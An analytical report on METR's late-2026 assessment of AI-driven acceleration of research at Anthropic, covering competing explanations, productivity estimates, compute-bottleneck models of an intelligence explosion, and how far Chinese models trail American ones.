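METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 key employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

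The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the newer models account for the difference.

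METR combined the index with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed. They had reason to doubt a large acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute.

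METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but it grew no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent refers to the added pace, Anthropic without AI would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers said AI mostly assists them and rarely makes important contributions on its own. METR also saw no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

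Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The index's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2, so a precise crossing date would mean little.

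### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

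Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

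The 80 percent figure is therefore expert testimony, and in the published interviews some researchers emphasize other factors. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted and METR describes only as a non-AI factor.

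The estimate of 1.9 is better supported, but it also depends on how METR analyzed the data, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change at Anthropic, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

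### The debate over the Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company calculated that the model scored 5.8 points above the trend line of its predecessors, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above the line. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, so the jump may be a one-time gain from a bigger training run, with no change in Anthropic's underlying pace. If so, a trend line fitted to models from before and after the jump would overstate that pace.

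Mowshowitz was always skeptical of this reading but considers it valid if the data include only public models. The main evidence against it is that internal models continued to improve quickly after Mythos, which a single jump does not explain.

A jump could still account for part of the acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, which fitted the data quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from Mythos after it became available internally. These fits use few models, and dprkay chose where to put the breaks after seeing the data. The acceleration remains in both fits, but the lasting part may be nearer 1.6 times than 1.9.

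METR's finding on compute also makes a one-time jump harder to defend, because an unusually large training run should have stood out in the company's records. dprkay reconciles the two by suggesting that Mythos may have had about as much training compute as the long-term trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had much less. Mythos would then look exceptional mainly because Anthropic's other new models were small for their time. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic improved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently twice as fast.

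### A delayed effect of reasoning training

A more serious challenge about the cause of the speed-up came in November 2026, when the blogger nostalgebraist separated the industry's record scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration turned out to have occurred at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no change of pace that year, but their pace also roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in public scores.

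OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, some company should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, a year later than at OpenAI. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling, so a speedup of this size can happen without them.

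The industry-wide figures support this. Epoch AI's line for the best models has been roughly straight since September 2024, and METR's estimate for all developers is only 1.4. Combined totals can also mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating acceleration. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

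METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out a delayed RL effect, because a company can move compute from pre-training to RL without increasing the total any faster. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance mattered a great deal in late 2025. Its disagreement with nostalgebraist is mostly about what was sustaining the faster pace a year later. Gains from AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve, while gains from RL should fade as it takes up more of the training compute, and dprkay believes RL's share is already very high. If Anthropic's pace holds through 2027, METR's explanation will be much more plausible. For now, a delayed RL effect is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, but there is little public evidence about what sustains it.

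### Why faster researchers speed up progress by less

If AI is doubling Anthropic's rate of progress, it must be making the company's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) gives three reasons for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

One reason is that researchers improve software, which is only part of effective compute. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software must make up the whole difference. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then

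required speed-up in software progress = a + (a − 1) × c/s

Here a is the speed-up in overall progress, and c and s are the logarithms of the yearly growth factors for training compute and software efficiency. Epoch AI's best guesses are that compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, which gives c/s = 0.70. Doubling the pace of overall progress then requires software to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3.

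Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of software progress = constant × √(research labor × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, four times as much labor only doubles the pace of software progress, so the required speed-up in labor is the square of the speed-up in that pace. The table applies both steps to METR's central estimate, to the ends of its plausible range, and to 1.8, which is the speed-up from AI if METR's 80 percent share is applied to a doubling.

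| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 3.0 | 4.4 | 19 |

Cotra's last reason is that ideas get harder to find. At the old pace of progress, hiring and additional compute offset this. At twice the pace, a company uses up the easier ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster than before, so the help from AI must keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, research labor must be about ten times as productive.

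The estimate depends heavily on its starting point, as the table shows. If AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.3, researchers need to be only a little over twice as productive. The equal weights for labor and compute are also an assumption, and nobody has measured them at Anthropic.

Economists have proposed much stricter limits, in which a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of extra labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest of these limits, because labor sped up and compute did not. That follows only if AI labor caused the doubling, since a doubling caused by RL would be weak evidence of how well labor can substitute for compute. Davidson accepts that some of the acceleration came from RL and thinks compute may still become a limit later.

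### How much faster do researchers work?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra points out that the new figure is close to the tenfold estimate, but a rough calculation and a casual poll could easily agree by chance. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

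Outsiders had raised similar doubts in the spring, when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

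Controlled trials show why researchers distrust self-reports. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later trial suggested that the tools had begun to help. Programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time. The true gain may have been much larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. The results predate the models that Anthropic was using in October 2026.

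Records of code avoid the problems of polls but have others. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as valuable as before and found, under every economic model tried, that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the result depends on the assumption about quality. A productivity gain just above twofold would be enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 but far too little to double its pace.

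In a differently worded survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Their answers were more modest, with medians of 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. If a team with agents could lose 40 percent of its people and still get as much done as the full team without agents, each remaining person would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. Under Cotra's formula, the answer about compute implies a gain of 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. If agents made people ten times as productive, a team should be willing to give up 90 percent of its headcount. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, which would make these figures too low. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain, at least at OpenAI.

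OpenAI's data on individual tasks may explain the difference. Agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. When AI speeds up only some tasks, the tasks it doesn't speed up soon take up most of the day. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)).

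## What would slower growth in computing power do to progress?

AI assistance uses chips that a developer could have used for something else. When chips are short, the developer has to train a smaller model than it planned, run fewer experiments or give its users less inference. Users notice a cut in inference within days, as they did in 2026, and the company loses revenue that would have paid for more chips. A smaller training run makes the next model weaker, some months later. Running fewer experiments doesn't harm a model already in training, but it slows the search for better algorithms and data, which weakens later models.

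### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that growth in compute will slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. They use "lead time" to mean the time between planning a new model and deploying it, including the time it takes to buy or build whatever the developer needs first.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
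|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho also expect investors to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, because nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn. Longer lead times extend the wait at each stage. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to around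 2035.

That expansion is about 67-fold, so a delay of one year for each tenfold increase would add less than two years. Most of the five-year delay comes from Edelman and Ho's assumption that delays accumulate as the stock grows, which depends on investors waiting for results. In 2026 many investors didn't wait, as Anthropic's debt-financed data centers show, and OpenAI's spending on compute was growing faster than when the essay appeared. The argument is stronger for chip factories, because Edelman and Ho give no example of a factory built as quickly as xAI's Colossus data center, which took 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

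Lead times limit a developer's total stock of chips, and training runs can go on growing for a while after the total slows. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep up fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another one to two years by giving training a larger share. An illustration shows why the reprieve is so short. Final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose a developer starts from that share, its total R&D compute merely doubles each year, and it insists on fivefold growth in training:

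| Year | Total R&D compute | Final training runs | Left for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,250 | Impossible |

Training runs grow normally for two years, but experiments stop growing in the second year, and the plan needs more chips than the developer has in the third. Anyone who tracks only the size of training runs would therefore notice the shortage late.

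### A forecast of time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They start from two observations about 2018–2025: the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did OpenAI's R&D compute, which they estimated from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then make two assumptions:

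horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is software efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second line is a standard economic model of research. More experiments bring faster improvement, and λ sets how much faster. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing the second line by A shows that software improves at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, that rate settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E (in logarithms). With compute growing as quickly as it does, settling takes only months. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of R&D compute, then

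growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the software stays the same. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have been constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The claim about γ was checked with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a recipe but differ in training compute. One slope fitted all the combinations of family and benchmark fairly well, and accounted for 95 percent of the variation within them after a correction for models trained with too little data for their size. The trend leveled off slightly for the largest models. These results give some support to a constant γ, but none to the more contestable assumption that experiment compute alone drives software progress.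 If software had improved steadily for some other reason, such as hiring, the horizon and compute would have followed the same two straight lines. The assumption also rules out a software-only feedback loop in advance.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these plans, growth in compute slows around 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than if compute had stayed on trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. There were also hints in the largest models that γ declines with scale. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew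 from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates are outdated because it used the old doubling time of seven months, about twice the current one. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours to a month of work (about 166 hours) by around September 2027. OpenAI's planned slowdown would begin after that, too late to delay the milestone.

The faster pace is also a problem for the theory. Under the formula, the horizon can grow faster only if compute does. Yet METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the similar speed-up at Anthropic. The ratio between the two growth rates has evidently changed, whether through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or help from AI, so a forecast that applies the old ratio to future compute growth would be wrong. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress, but strict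 proportionality is hard to defend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already predicted a less than proportional effect, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

The fixed split of compute between training and experiments matters too. With λ/β at about 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues quote for OpenAI, the formula favors an almost even split. Moving from a 10 percent training share to an even split would nearly triple effective compute, a one-time gain that could hide a slowdown for a year or so. But OpenAI spent only a small share of its compute on final runs, which suggests that experiments are worth more to it than the formula implies.

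### If software progress does not depend on compute

Without the assumption about experiments, slower growth in compute reduces progress less. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and compute growth then falls to twofold.

| Case | Compute growth | Software growth | Effective compute, one year | Effective compute, three years |
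|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 1,728-fold |
| Software unaffected | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| Software slows in proportion | 2-fold | 1.73-fold | 3.5-fold | 42-fold |

The logarithmic growth rate of effective compute falls from 2.48 a year (ln 4 + ln 3) to 1.79 (ln 2 + ln 3) if software progress is unaffected, a 28 percent slowdown. If software slows in proportion, its logarithmic growth rate also halves, from threefold a year to 1.73-fold (√3), and effective compute grows 50 percent more slowly. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 9.7 months in the first case and every 14 months in the second.

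A slowdown in compute alone matters less if software is already improving quickly. The loss in the milder case is only 19 percent if software progress is tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, instead of threefold.

Whitfill and colleagues come closest to this case in an appendix that adds human researchers to the model. They give labor two thirds of the weight in research and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because human staff grows much more slowly than compute. A workforce of AI researchers could grow far faster, in which case the result would depend on what those researchers can do without more chips.

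### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research. AI systems would improve AI software, which would make them more capable or more numerous, and progress would accelerate without new hardware. Tom Davidson takes this possibility seriously, but in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* he calls a shortage of compute the best objection to it.

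The usual measure of how much progress research produces is the returns to research, r. In Ho's essay on software progress for Epoch AI, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency needs four times the cumulative effort, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, cumulative effort has to grow only 1.4-fold, and each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

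Ho thinks those estimates need two corrections. They assume that software efficiency has grown threefold a year, and a tenfold rate would roughly double r if research effort grew as assumed. But much of the measured progress may come from scale-dependent improvements, in which case the estimates count gains from buying more chips as gains from research. Ho knows of no model of the explosion that accounts for this. AI researchers might get around the dependence on scale by finding ideas that work well without larger training runs, or by building better RL environments. Ho suspects such ideas are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than it first seemed but still possible, and puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 percent.

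The returns parameter treats research effort as a single quantity, but research needs both labor and compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines the two in a formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and plentiful labor can largely make up for scarce chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be.

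The difference is small while labor and compute are roughly in balance and enormous when they are not. If both have equal weight and experiment compute stays fixed, research effort rises as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Tenfold labor | 100-fold labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | No limit |

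With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to grow along with training runs, so the same number of chips would run fewer useful experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating σ by giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A much cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

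AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this as a constraint separate from training and experiments. This constraint is no longer small. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, running these agents leaves fewer chips for the experiments they are supposed to design.

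Whitfill also worked with Cunningham and seven others on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute. Their condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from software) > 1

They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last term, which is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent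 more productive.

One estimate puts the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Self-reported gains tend to be too high, so the true figure is probably lower, which would put Anthropic below the threshold.

This conclusion is fragile, though. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while research inputs have grown only threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimated gain. But OpenAI's surge in coding agents suggests that research inputs now grow much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over two years of models is a poor guide to the newest ones.

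A shortage of experiment compute affects the middle term of the condition. As AI labor outgrows the chips available for experiments, each further gain in capability adds less to research. Acceleration can also stall because software efficiency has a limit. If AI mainly improves the low-level code that runs on the chips, and that code already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. The model therefore allows for both temporary growth spurts and continued acceleration.

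### METR's finding on bottlenecks

METR's investigation at Anthropic is the only outside assessment of these limits at a frontier company. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion. According to Infobae, METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot tell why METR's understanding changed or how close any limit was.

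The finding conflicts less with the case for strong bottlenecks than it appears to. METR observed a company whose spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it could not see what the same researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips, or one that only doubled. Preventing progress is also a much stricter test of a bottleneck than slowing it by a quarter or a half. A weakness of Ho's case is that the evidence on scale-dependent improvements comes only from small experiments.

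Whitfill and Cunningham, in an informal note for METR (2026), consider whether shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could cause an acceleration to fade. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. For the year to late 2027, METR's finding is a fair reason not to expect an abrupt stop at Anthropic as long as the company can keep buying chips, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if the company could not.

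### Cheaper old capabilities, dearer new ones

During a chip shortage, frontier models can become more expensive to train while existing capabilities become cheaper. Software progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any existing capability, while developers use more compute to reach the next one. Suppose that chip rents rise 50 percent in a year, software efficiency triples, and the largest training run uses four times as much compute as the last. Training a model equal to last year's best then takes a third of the compute at 1.5 times the price, so it costs half as much. The largest training run costs six times as much as the last.

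If the shortage also slows software progress to 1.73-fold, last year's capability gets only 13 percent cheaper. Both the price relief ordinary users can expect and the pace of progress therefore depend on how far software can improve without more chips, which is unknown.

Running a model follows a similar pattern. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26 percent fewer compute steps on average, according to The Decoder. Ornn recorded a 35 percent rise in H100 rents, so the saving would only just have canceled the higher rent (0.74 × 1.35 ≈ 1). That is tolerable for customers who need only the older performance, but those who want the newest capability usually also pay for a larger model or longer reasoning.

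Better software can even raise chip rents. Todd notes that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. High H100 rents can therefore mean either that progress is about to run short of compute or that progress has made compute more valuable.

When chips are scarce, customers must pay enough for access to the newest models to compete with other uses of the chips, including the developer's own research. A company whose agents speed up work on its next model may gain more by keeping chips for them than by selling inference to the public. Outsiders would then get the best models later or with tighter limits. Large customers can protect themselves with long contracts and advance payments, which small companies and universities can rarely afford.

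Older capabilities, including dangerous ones, will probably keep spreading despite the shortage. Ho gives the example of a model that can help a novice develop a biological weapon. Once one company has trained such a model, software progress brings it within reach of people with far less compute. A shortage stops this only if the price of renting compute rises as fast as software reduces the amount needed.

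Scarce compute also makes AI progress harder for outsiders to study. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, told Ho that they were small largely because his team had so little compute. Testing at a larger scale how much software progress depends on compute would require the same chips that the shortage has made expensive.

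## How far do Chinese models trail American ones?

Chinese developers have fewer and weaker chips than their American competitors, yet most estimates from 2026 put their best models only four to eight months behind. By some measures, the two countries are almost level. The size of the lead affects policy as well as business. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

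### Counting the months

The lag is the number of months between an American model reaching a capability level and a Chinese model matching it. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available, as scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out, then drops. A lag quoted on the day of such a release is therefore close to the lowest it will be for some time.

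Because new models raise scores in jumps, the measured lag also depends on which American model it is counted from. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 156 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 151 in September. No American model scored above 151 until July, so the lag is two months under Epoch AI's rule. Counted from the January model, it is eight months. Interpolating between the two American models puts the American frontier at 151 in February, which makes the lag seven months. One can also fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. Fitted lines depend less on the timing of any one release but can hide a sudden change of pace.

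The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applies several of these methods to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March), a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The lag was 6.1 months when estimated from fitted lines. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months by fitted lines.

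The choice of benchmarks explains most of that difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Kimi K3 scored lower on it than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3 scored 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The lower end is about the level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and the upper end about that of GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so the lag could be between three and seven months even if everyone agreed on the method.

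These figures all measure past lags. The forward-looking lag, the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, has to be forecast. Using the fitted lines, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos was announced, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is much longer than the backward-looking lag, partly because Mythos was well above the earlier American trend.

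### Comparing the measurements

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two results seem to show China catching up.

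Estimates of the lag aren't directly comparable because they use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. In the 2026 estimate, an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, given the error in both scores. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months for open-weight models, which include some American ones such as Meta's Llama family. On the closest available comparison, the gap grew slightly between the two estimates. The average difference in 2026 was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

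The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found the model about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed similarly to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a six-month lag. The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese models are catching up, because the tests of V4 Pro included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which it did poorly, and the tests of GLM-5.2 left them out.

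Stanford University's AI Index gave the most optimistic assessment for China, calling the gap effectively closed. It cited a 2.7 percent difference in user-preference ratings in March 2026. These ratings come from sites like Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. At ratings of around 1,500, it equals about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

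Votes on ordinary questions are also a poor way to detect a lag. In late November 2026, two Anthropic models released nine months apart, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November), both had a rating of 1503 on Arena's overall list, although they are more than 15 points apart on the ECI. A Chinese model can therefore come close to the top of Arena's list while trailing by six months or more.

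On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed only about 7 percent of the time. People who vote on everyday answers rarely set tasks that hard, so they may barely notice a gap that is large for difficult work.

| Source | Models and date | Measure | Result |
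|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Stanford's AI Index | Best models, March 2026 | User votes | 2.7% difference in rating |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains, some private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four domains, one private test | About 6 months |
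| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months (6.1 by fitted lines) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months (2.9 by fitted lines) |

### Do Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in use?

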